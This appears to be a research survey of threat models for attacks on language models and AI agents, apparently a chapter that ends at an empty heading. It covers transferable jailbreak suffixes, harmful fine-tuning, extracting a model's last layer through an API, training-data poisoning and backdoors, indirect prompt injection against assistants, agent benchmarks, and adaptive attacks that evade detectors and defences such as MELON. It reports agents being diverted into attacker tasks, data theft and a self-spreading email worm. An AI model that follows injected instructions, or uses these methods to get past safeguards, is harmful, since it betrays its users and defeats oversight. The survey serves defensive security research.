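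These calculations all run on hardware that the attacker controls, without querying the closed model, so no provider can count them, charge for them or cut them off. The closed models received at most four prompts for each request, three with different suffixes and one with a longer suffix that joined the three together. A strict query limit doesn't stop this attack, and neither does keeping the weights secret.

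Zou and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of the four prompts worked. On 388 harmful requests, the success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on PaLM-2, 47.9% on Claude 1, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Without a suffix, none of the five models complied with more than 8.0% of the requests. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues suspect that this helped the attack on OpenAI's models. Success on closed models rose during the first half of one search for a suffix and then began to fall, a sign that the suffix was starting to fit the quirks of the open models.

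One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the attack had failed against GPT-3.5, and then succeeded with nearly all of them.

Refined versions of the method have worked much less well on newer models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) again optimises a suffix on Vicuna for 500 steps. Its success rate is 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but stays low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. For prompt injection, Hofer and colleagues optimised suffixes on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and kept 20 pairs of tasks on which the attack had worked at least sometimes. The same suffixes succeeded in roughly 22% to 36% of attempts on other Qwen models. They mostly failed on models from other developers, where the highest success rate was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

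Part of the drop in attack success comes from safeguards outside the model. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports relatively low success on closed models such as GPT-5, mainly because a separate filter checks answers after the model writes them. In many of the blocked cases, the model had already begun to comply. A downloaded model comes without that filter, so an experiment on one can correctly show how models behave but overestimate the attack's success against the product.

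Some papers also keep testing old products. *SALSA* (November 2026) trains a suffix generator on attacks against three newer open models, but its closed targets are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Results on those two models are weak evidence about the products people use now.

### Changing the weights without seeing them

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2023 OpenAI began to offer this for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Customers upload examples, and the company trains a private copy of the model on its own machines. The customer can then query the copy without seeing its weights.

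Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, assume an attacker who has access to a provider's fine-tuning service and little else. The attacker chooses the training examples and the number of passes through them, and the provider controls the rest of the training. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, made the model comply with nearly any harmful instruction. They tested this with 330 instructions for things that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit.

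Because a provider could screen the uploads for harmful content, Qi and colleagues wrote another ten examples that contained nothing toxic but taught the model to put obedience first. Training on them also removed most of the model's refusals. Even ordinary instruction datasets weakened the safety training, though less.

An attacker who can fine-tune a model without seeing its weights is black-box on the usual scale, which ranks attackers only by what they can see. Yet this attacker can change the weights, which a white-box attacker in image research normally could not. Calling an attacker "black-box" therefore does not rule out fine-tuning. The damage is limited because the attacker changes only their own copy of the model. That is enough for a jailbreak, but it does not give someone who injects content direct control over another person's assistant.

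### Probabilities withdrawn, then partly recovered

Model providers used to return the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens, as well as text, through their APIs, the interfaces programs use to send requests to a model. Customers could also add a bias to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely, for example to keep an answer to a fixed format.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used these two features to copy the last layer of several OpenAI models. Before a model picks a token, its last layer computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The list of scores is z = W·g, where g is a list of h internal numbers and W is a table of weights with one row for each token. In a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, h might be a few thousand. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only h independent ways, however many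 prompts the attacker sends. An attacker who collects slightly more than h lists can count the independent directions to learn h, the model's width. The same calculation yields W, up to a change of coordinates.

No provider returned full lists of scores, so the attack rebuilds them. The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushes them into the visible top five beside a reference token R. For each boosted token i, the returned log probabilities y reveal the difference between the original scores:

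zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Repeating this across the vocabulary recovers the list for one prompt. With OpenAI's permission, the team used millions of queries to extract the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they recovered only the width, which they agreed not to publish, and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost between $2,000 and $8,000. They saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it.

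OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack costs about ten times as much if customers cannot combine a bias with log probabilities. These changes also affected jailbreak and injection research, because some attacks used log probabilities to judge whether a new wording worked better. The assumption that an attacker could read log probabilities was realistic in 2023, but it came to overstate the attacker's access to services that withdrew them.

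Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, recovered a similar signal from Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini, which reported the loss on each training example. Customers could set the learning rate, which scales each change to the model, as low as about 10⁻⁴⁵. This left the model practically unchanged, so the reported loss showed how close it already was to giving the answer the attacker wanted. The service shuffled the examples before it reported the losses, but it used the same shuffle for every set of a given size. The team could therefore work out the order using examples whose losses they could rank in advance.

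Their attacker is a content injector who has signed up as a developer. The program adds 40 tokens around a handwritten injection and improves them over 45 rounds. Each round uses two fine-tuning jobs, each with 1,000 candidates, for a total of 90 jobs and 90,000 loss values per injection. That is about a third of the 256,000 in the search by Zou and colleagues. Google charged nothing for fine-tuning at the time, and all the attacks together cost less than $10, but each injection took about 15 hours for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

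| Attack success rate on 40 injections | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten injection alone | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Same search, with random numbers in place of losses | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Search guided by the reported losses | 82.0% | 65.3% |

Almost half of the improvement came from trying many variants, which needs no special access. The losses added about 21 percentage points on each model.

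Separately from its use of the fine-tuning service, the attack assumes that a real attacker knows or can guess the system prompt and the user's question, because each search ran on the complete prompt. Google had earlier looked for injections that work regardless of the prompt. According to Labunets and colleagues, it used 15 million queries and internal access to Gemini 1.5 Flash and succeeded in at most 9% of cases. The fine-tuning attack did much better with far less access because its attacker knew more about the victim's request.

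Labunets and colleagues reported their findings to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025 Google raised the minimum learning rate to 10⁻³ and made the service process at least four examples at a time, so that customers could no longer match losses to individual examples. OpenAI had raised its minimum around January, for reasons the team did not know. The assumption that outsiders cannot obtain a usable loss from the Gemini API was too strict when the team ran its tests, but Google's changes made it valid again for this attack. The team doubts that such limits can be tightened much further, because legitimate customers also need small learning rates.

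### When an open model is a fair stand-in

Researchers often test open-weight models because they can control every detail, and then write about language models in general. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) checked 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 for nine common pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. One pitfall, which it calls the surrogate fallacy, is extending findings from particular models to others without enough testing. This was present, partly present or likely present in 34 papers (47.2%), only five of which discussed it. About half of the 72 papers use language models for jobs such as finding software bugs, so the figure does not describe attack research alone.

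The most common pitfall was failing to identify the model precisely. It affected 53 papers (73.6%) throughout and another nine in part, and none of them mentioned it. To show the effect, Evertz and colleagues put a secret key in a model's system prompt and tried to extract it with 16 types of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts and the next version in 16.11%, although many papers would refer to both by the same name.

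Open models vary as well, because people often run them in quantised form, with each weight stored in fewer bits to save memory. CodeLlama 7B leaked the key in 18.21% of attempts at full precision and in 69.52% in one distributor's version with 2 bits per weight. At 4 bits, that distributor's version leaked the key in 15.49% of attempts and another's in 58.16%. Fine-tuning can have just as large an effect. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes optimised on a base model largely stop working on versions adapted with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small add-on to the weights.

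An open model is a fair stand-in for a product if the product runs the same weights, with the same compression and fine-tuning, and if the test includes the product's filters. Companies that build on open-weight models can meet this standard. If the product runs something else, the experiment can still show that a type of attack is possible, but the measured success rate applies only to the model tested.

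Researchers who develop an attack on an open model can test the finished attack on the deployed system, as Zou and colleagues did. They then do not have to argue that the open model resembles the target, because they used it only as a tool to build the attack. Showing that a defence works is harder. If a suffix from an open model fails on a closed one, this shows only that the one suffix failed. An attacker who can optimise against the closed model itself, as Labunets and colleagues could, may still succeed. Low transfer rates in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that closed models resist attack.

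### Getting poisoned data into a dataset

Research on classifiers often assumed that the attacker controlled 10% to 30% of the training data, a share that practitioners surveyed in 2023 seldom found realistic. Language and image models are trained on billions of items collected from the web, so even 1% would be at least tens of millions of items. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) objected that a vast literature simply assumes the attacker can alter the data, and they set out to find how an outsider could do it.

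Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the listed domains have since expired, so anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Earlier work had found that 0.01% was enough for some attacks, but it assumed the attacker could also change the captions, whereas someone who buys domains controls only the images.

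Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way. It regularly publishes a snapshot of its articles, made by a program that copies them in a documented order. An attacker can predict to the minute when the program will copy an article and vandalise the article just beforehand. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the altered version.

The team assumes an unskilled attacker with little money who knows only what the dataset's maintainers publish. It also assumes that the defenders are slow or inattentive in two ways: people who download an image dataset do not check whether the files have changed, and Wikipedia's editors need some time to notice an edit. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted a check that compares each file with a digital fingerprint of the original, so for them the assumption that nobody checks, which was sound in early 2023, is now out of date.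 The team knew of no real attack of either kind.

### A number of documents instead of a share

Earlier experiments on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, let the attacker control a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Larger models received proportionally more clean text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the main runs.

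Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, and was meant to implant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at all four model sizes, but the attack did not succeed with 100.

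The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares that amount with the older assumption of 0.1%.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The poisoned share of the larger model's training data was less than a twentieth of the smaller model's, but the attack worked equally well. Assuming that the attacker had to poison 0.1% of the data would have meant overestimating the amount needed about 29-fold for the smaller model and more than 600-fold for the larger one. The error grows with the dataset, so it is worst for the biggest models. More training data also helps the attacker, because there are more places to plant the same 250 documents.

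Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. The result was similar when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

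The finding has limits. Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, and a behaviour more useful to an attacker might take more documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to poison depends on how far training has progressed as well as on model size, so a document count from one stage of training may not hold at another.

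### From web comments to a working agent

Souly and colleagues assumed that their attacker already had the 250 places in the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how hard it would be to get them by posting comments on other people's websites. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters that remove poor or non-English text. Multiplied together, these figures give a 0.13% chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data.

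At that rate, 250 successes would take about 190,000 attempts, which an automated commenting program could make. But the comparison favors the attacker, because the comments averaged 37.5 words on pages full of other text, whereas the documents in the 2025 experiments averaged 1,680 tokens and consisted largely of attack material. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments are as effective as 250 such documents. Graf and colleagues also found that gibberish attacks do not survive when a model rewrites the training text, as some developers now have it do, but about two-thirds of planted factual claims did.

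They then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over another. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, preference for the favoured brand rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After instruction tuning on clean data, a form of post-training, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean post-training to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The attacker could add text to the pretraining data but knew nothing about the rest of the process. Many of the poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical notes and stated as fact that a certain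 trigger calls for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

With 0.1% of the data poisoned in this way, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. These results are for a naturally occurring trigger, a file path containing a particular company's name. The victim's own files supply this trigger, whereas research on backdoors often assumes that the attacker must also get the trigger into the input later, as a content injector would. With a rare string that the attacker has to plant, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%.

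Hu and colleagues showed that their backdoor survived post-training, a question the 2025 work had left open. They did not settle how many poisoned documents an attack needs. They trained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data. The main runs used 100 million poisoned tokens, over 200 times as many as in the 250 documents of the 2025 work. At the lowest rate they tried, 0.0005% or about 500,000 tokens, the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time.

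The two 2026 studies differ in the behaviour, the wording of the poison and the post-training, so it isn't clear why size helped the attacker in one and the defender in the other. A threat model for poisoning now needs to state how many documents the attacker can place, how they get past the filters and which behaviour has to survive post-training, none of which is given by a percentage.

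## From hostile users to hostile content: the first agent benchmarks, 2023 to 2025

In early research on attacking products built from language models, the attacker was a user who wanted something the developer had forbidden, and the victim was the developer or the model's provider. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. Perez and Ribeiro had written inputs that made applications built on GPT-3 drop their intended task or reveal the developer's hidden instructions. Soon after ChatGPT's release, users reported getting round its content rules by describing a fictional scenario in which the chatbot had no restrictions.

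A hostile user writes the whole request, sees every reply and can try again at once, but mostly affects their own conversation. Filters were built with this attacker in mind. By spring 2023, Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, ended the conversation if a user typed a jailbreak. When Greshake and colleagues put such text in a web page the chatbot was reading, it complied. Microsoft seemed to be filtering what users typed but not what the chatbot read.

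### The user becomes the victim

Greshake and colleagues, who first published their work in February 2023, assumed a benign user instead of a hostile one. Their attacker is a content injector, who might promote a web page in search results, send an email or add a comment to a public code package. The attacker needs no access to the model and almost no knowledge of it, but may gain the user's private data or the use of any tools the user has connected.

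The old assumption that the attacker is the user was sound for a chatbot that answered only from its own weights and the user's messages. It became too narrow when products began to read web pages and email, because it left out everyone else who could write to those sources.

The team ran most of the more alarming demonstrations on a mock chat application that it built on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model. The application could search, open web pages, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes, but every tool returned content that the team had prepared. In one demonstration, an email made the assistant forward the same email to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would. In another, planted text made the assistant save the attack in its notes, and the attack took effect again when the assistant read them in a later session. The assistant also fetched new instructions from a mock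 attacker's server, but in that demonstration the attacker already controlled the assistant at the start.

Bing Chat was a real product that Microsoft's Edge browser could show in a sidebar, where it read whatever page the user had open. The team hid instructions in HTML files on their own computers and opened them in the browser. Bing Chat then tried to coax the user into revealing their name, promoted a link for claiming a fake gift card, and denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The team also tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Instructions in a comment inside an imported package could change its suggestions, but the effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and was much weaker in larger programs.

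Greshake and colleagues did not test whether a stranger's public page would reach a victim through an ordinary search, because they would have had to plant injections where other people's chatbots could find them. They also had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, so their warnings about those products were predictions. They reported no success rates but said their prompts often worked on the first attempt.

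The prediction about plugins soon proved right. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) cites documented cases in which injections against ChatGPT plugins stole conversation histories and private code.

### What three benchmarks let the attacker write

A benchmark has to fix the attacker's powers so that researchers can compare models. *InjecAgent* gives a model one poisoned tool response and checks what the model does next. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the agent carry out whole tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a browser and working copies of the software-development platform GitLab and the forum Reddit.

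| | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may write | all of one text field in one tool response, such as a review or shared note | text at marked places that outsiders could plausibly fill, such as an email body or web page | issues, posts and comments from an ordinary account |
| How the agent comes to read it | the test starts with the text already delivered | the text goes into results that the user's task requires | the test sends the agent to the page |
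| Knowledge of the user and task | neither appears in the text | the user's name, but not the task | the user's exact request; a weaker version omits it |
| Knowledge of the model | none used | its name | black-box access only |
| Attempts per case | one fixed text, with or without a standard opening line | one fixed text; an optional score counts the best of four | one handwritten text |
| Number of cases | 1,054 | 629 | 84 |

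All three benchmarks assume that the attack text reaches the agent. AgentDojo lists the tool calls that solve each user task, finds the places in their results where an outsider could write, and puts the attack text there. This makes a failed attack easier to interpret, since the agent has probably seen the text and resisted it. But the score doesn't reflect the difficulty of getting the agent to read the text, which was an obstacle in the harder levels of the *LLMail-Inject* contest.

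Zhan and colleagues combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, 30 that harm the user directly and 32 that steal data. GPT-4 drafted the instructions, and about 30% lacked a detail that the tool needed, such as the currency for a sale of Bitcoin. The team added the missing details because an agent would have stopped to ask for them, which would have looked like resistance to the attack. This change also assumes that the attacker has some knowledge of the victim's tools.

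An attack's success depended more on where the attacker could write than on what the attacker asked for. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between success and the user's request, including the field that carried the attack, was 0.28 for direct harm and 0.31 for data theft, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for the attacker's instruction. Attacks worked better in fields that can hold almost any text, such as the body of a tweet, than in more restricted ones, such as the name of a calendar event. The overall score nevertheless gives an attack in a product review, which anyone can post, the same weight as one in a note shared among a few people.

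Evtimov and colleagues objected that earlier work on web agents often gave the attacker control of a whole website. Someone who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page can collect every visitor's card number without hijacking an agent. Other studies had laid coloured attack text over a page without explaining how an outsider could make the site display it. In their benchmark, WASP, the attacker can open an issue or post a comment but cannot change the layout, create a pop-up or edit other people's comments.

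Li later applied the same test to computing clusters, asking whether the attacker could do the same harm without the agent. The objection is convincing for large sites that the user already trusts. It is weaker for an agent that browses freely, because anyone can set up a website and fully control it. The site's owner cannot normally read a visitor's email, but might be able to through a visiting agent that has access to the mailbox. Assuming full control of a page is therefore sound when the attacker owns the page, but too generous when the attacker can only post a comment on GitLab.

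### The value of knowing a name or a task

Debenedetti and colleagues measured how much it helped an attacker to know the names of the model and the user. Their standard attack text is disguised as an important message from the user and asks the model to do the attacker's task first. It normally addresses the model by name and is signed with the user's name. They tested it on GPT-4o with correct, incorrect and neutral names.

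| Names in the message | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither name | 45.8% |
| Correct user, model not named | 46.1% |
| Correct model, user not named | 44.8% |
| Both correct | 47.7% |
| Wrong user, model not named | 23.2% |
| Wrong model, user not named | 23.7% |

Knowing both names added 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance, as the margin of error on the benchmark's main result for GPT-4o is 3.9 points either way. A wrong name cut the success rate by about half. An attacker who is unsure of the user's name should therefore leave it out. If p is the chance that a guess is right, naming the user pays only when

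46.1p + 23.2(1 − p) > 45.8

which requires p to be above about 98.7%. Assuming that the attacker knows the names is generous for many real attackers, but here it hardly changed the result, because an attacker without them could use neutral wording and do almost as well.

The wording made far more difference. Debenedetti and colleagues also tried three other texts on GPT-4o, including the one from InjecAgent, and these succeeded in 3.7% to 5.7% of cases. With the same access, the "important message" succeeded at least eight times as often.

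Knowing the user's task helped the attacker more than knowing names. The main attack in WASP repeats the user's request and claims that the agent must visit a certain page to complete it. In tests on agents that had been warned about injections, the attack diverted GPT-4o in 22.6% of cases when it mentioned the request and in 7.1% when it referred only to "your task". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 50.0% and 32.1%. A commenter on a public page would rarely know the exact request, so the main WASP figures favor the attacker on this point, even though the benchmark strictly limits what the attacker can write.

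### Agents that start an attack and fail to finish it

Evtimov and colleagues scored each attack twice. A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the injection had diverted it from the user's task. A program then checked whether the attacker's goal, such as adding an access key to a project, had been met on the website.

| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal met |
|---|---|---|
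| OpenAI o1, more vulnerable set-up | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, calling browser tools | 53.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, with annotated screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% |

Most of the attacker's goals took several steps, and agents in early 2025 were bad at completing complicated browser tasks. Evtimov and colleagues traced GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that it took a first step towards the attacker's goal in nearly half the cases, but then often clicked on something irrelevant or went back to the user's request. They called this "security by incompetence" and warned that attacks might succeed more often as agents improved.

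The o1 result fits that warning. The percentages correspond to 14 completed attacks out of 72 diversions for o1, and 3 out of 36 for GPT-4o. AgentDojo had shown a similar pattern a year earlier. Command R+ completed 25.4% of ordinary tasks and 1.0% of the attacker's, whereas GPT-4o completed 69.0% and 47.7%. But Claude 3 Opus completed 66.6% of ordinary tasks, almost as many as GPT-4o, and only 11.3% of the attacker's. Greater ability makes it easier for an agent to complete an attack it has accepted, but does not determine whether it accepts one.

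A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the agent resisted the attack or merely that it failed for another reason. Zhan and colleagues partly addressed this problem by leaving malformed answers out of their success rates, but it persists. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 at first had a success rate of zero on AgentDojo, but the model had often put off financial actions because details were missing. The researchers then told the agent that it had enough information to act, so that hesitation would not be mistaken for security. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) attributes the fairly low rate for one open model on legal tasks to the model's limited context, which made it miss some of the injected text.

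### The scores in late 2026

The content injector has become the usual attacker in research on agents. *AgentSecBench*, for example, states that the user's request is benign. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found three papers on agent security from 2023, 42 from 2024 and 121 from 2025, and reports that prompt injection and tool hijacking still dominate the field.

The original scores are out of date. On InjecAgent, GPT-4 with a general prompt explaining how to use tools followed 23.6% of the injections, or 47.0% when the attack opened with a standard line telling it to ignore earlier instructions. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to call tools followed 6.6% without that line and 7.1% with it. Zhan and colleagues warned at the time that developers could easily filter out a fixed opening line. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with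 Agent Swarms* (2026), the fixed attacks from InjecAgent and AgentDojo had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo to be extended, so that other researchers could add attacks aimed at particular defences. The benchmark has grown to 949 cases in the version used in *SecOPD* (2026), with all 320 additions in the office environment. But *SecOPD* still uses one of the benchmark's built-in fixed attacks.

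*On Task, Off Track* (October 2026) gives current figures for AgentDojo, with two rates for each model. With fixed targets, even the higher rate was only 2.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.5% for Claude Opus 5. With targets close to the user's own task, where the attacker wants a slightly wrong result, the higher rates were 32.4% and 7.5%. These figures cover only cases in which the agent reached the injected text, so this test also assumes that the text reaches the agent. To choose a target close to the user's task, an attacker has to know or guess roughly what the user asked for, so knowledge of the task is a more important assumption than it was in 2024.

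How much the user's request leaves for the agent to decide also affects the result. *AutoDojo* (2026) grouped the banking tasks this way and found that its generated attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7% of cases for the most open requests and 13.9% for fully specified ones. Both kinds of user are benign, so describing a user as benign gives little information about how exposed they are.

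In *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark, three fixed attack wordings succeeded in at most 5.0% of cases on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Repeated attempts still help the attacker when success rates are this low. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), attacks written by a model trained against a related target succeeded on GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.9% of cases with one attempt and 7.3% with ten.

Other recent tests give higher figures. *INFUSE* (2026) classified an average of 19.6% of runs as compromised by injections across the models it tested, and newer models were not consistently safer. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

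For web agents, *ANGLER* (2026) measures both engagement with an injection and completion of the attack, as WASP did. Its attacker can create pop-ups, an ability Evtimov and colleagues had ruled out for an ordinary commenter. GPT-4o engaged with 83.3% of the pop-ups and completed 42.3% of those attacks. For each of the four ways of planting an attack in the web environment, GPT-6.1 Sol engaged in at most 5.4% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in at most 2.3%. The newer agents rarely start the attack on this test, so their greater skill at finishing tasks helps the attacker little. They did much worse on what *ANGLER* calls direct prompt injection, which succeeded in 32.5% of cases against GPT-6.1 Sol and 32.9% against Claude Sonnet 5.5.

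## Attackers given time and knowledge, and defences built for them, 2025 to 2026

The first agent benchmarks relied on static attacks, which reuse the same wording against every defence. A developer can pass such a test by teaching a model or filter to recognise that wording, but an attacker who sees an attempt fail will try different wording. Language-model researchers inherited the rule that a defence must face such adaptive attacks from work on image classifiers, but they often ignored it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) judged the testing of language-model defences to be worse than that of image defences ten years earlier.

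### Attacks tailored to eight defences

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack for each of eight known defences. Their attacker can write only the outside content the agent reads, but has white-box access to the agent's model and the defence. They ran 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark on two small open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B.

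They started from the suffix search of Zou and colleagues and changed its target from a phrase of agreement to the opening words of a call to the attacker's tool. Some defences needed more. A detector, for instance, is a separate model that labels tool outputs as safe or malicious, so the attack text has to fool two models at once. The search then minimises a weighted sum:

L = α·L_attack + (1 − α)·L_detect

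L_attack falls as the agent becomes more likely to call the attacker's tool, and L_detect falls as the detector becomes more likely to pass the text. α sets the balance between the two. One detector flagged 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the optimised ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

Another defence paraphrases outside text before the agent reads it, which scrambles an optimised string. Zhan and colleagues therefore optimised a string that works on the agent, then a second string that makes the paraphraser reproduce the first.

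The adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 50% of cases against every defence on both agents. On Vicuna, the best defence had held the original attacks to a 12% success rate. On Llama, the original attacks had succeeded in 9% of cases with no defence, so the low rate reflected a weak attack at least as much as a strong model. But an outsider has no white-box access to a closed assistant and its filters, and the study did not establish how well an attacker with less access would do.

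### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, considered three levels of attacker access: white-box, black-box with the model's scores for possible outputs, and black-box with only the text it generates. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

All four kinds of attack repeat the same loop: generate some texts, score them, keep the best and use those to generate more. They differ in how they generate the texts.

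- Gradient attacks calculate which tokens to swap. The team considers them unreliable on text and used them against only one defence.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks train a language model to write injections or jailbreaks. It gets five tries per session, sees the response and a score after each, and training then strengthens whatever worked.
- Search attacks ask a language model to rewrite promising earlier attempts, while a second model grades the results from 1 to 10. Each search could use up to 800 queries.
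- Human attackers competed online for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

| Approach | Defences | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% for all three |
| Train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
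| Add a detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Run a check that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | every case for Data Sentinel, 76% or 95% for MELON |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. PIGuard resisted attacks best among the detectors, but it cut the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

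Knowing how the MELON defence works raised an attacker's success rate from 76% to 95%. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the outside text must have caused it, because the second run did not include the user's request. An attacker who knew nothing about this check, but had feedback on failed attempts, reached 76% by stumbling on texts that misled the agent only in the real run. An attacker who had read the MELON paper soon wrote texts that told the agent to behave differently when summarising, and reached 95%. The human contestants did not know which model they faced or that a defence might be present, yet at least one of them succeeded in every scenario the team compared.

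### Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching

Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for example with special delimiters, so that the model can recognise it and ignore any instructions in it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that request. Nasr and colleagues report in summary that attack success rates for both defences rise from as low as 1% under AgentDojo's static attack to more than 95% under search, but their full results are less uniform. Each cell below gives the success rate of the static attack, then that of the search.

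| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |

The 1% success rate was measured with Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injections. The static attack succeeded only 5% of the time against MetaSecAlign alone, so most of the apparent protection came from the model. On Gemini, Spotlighting did almost nothing even against the static attack.

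The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, the search worked less often on it than on the other models, and Spotlighting seems to have lowered the search's success rate further. Nasr and colleagues predict that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well.

Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

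### Whether cost deters attackers

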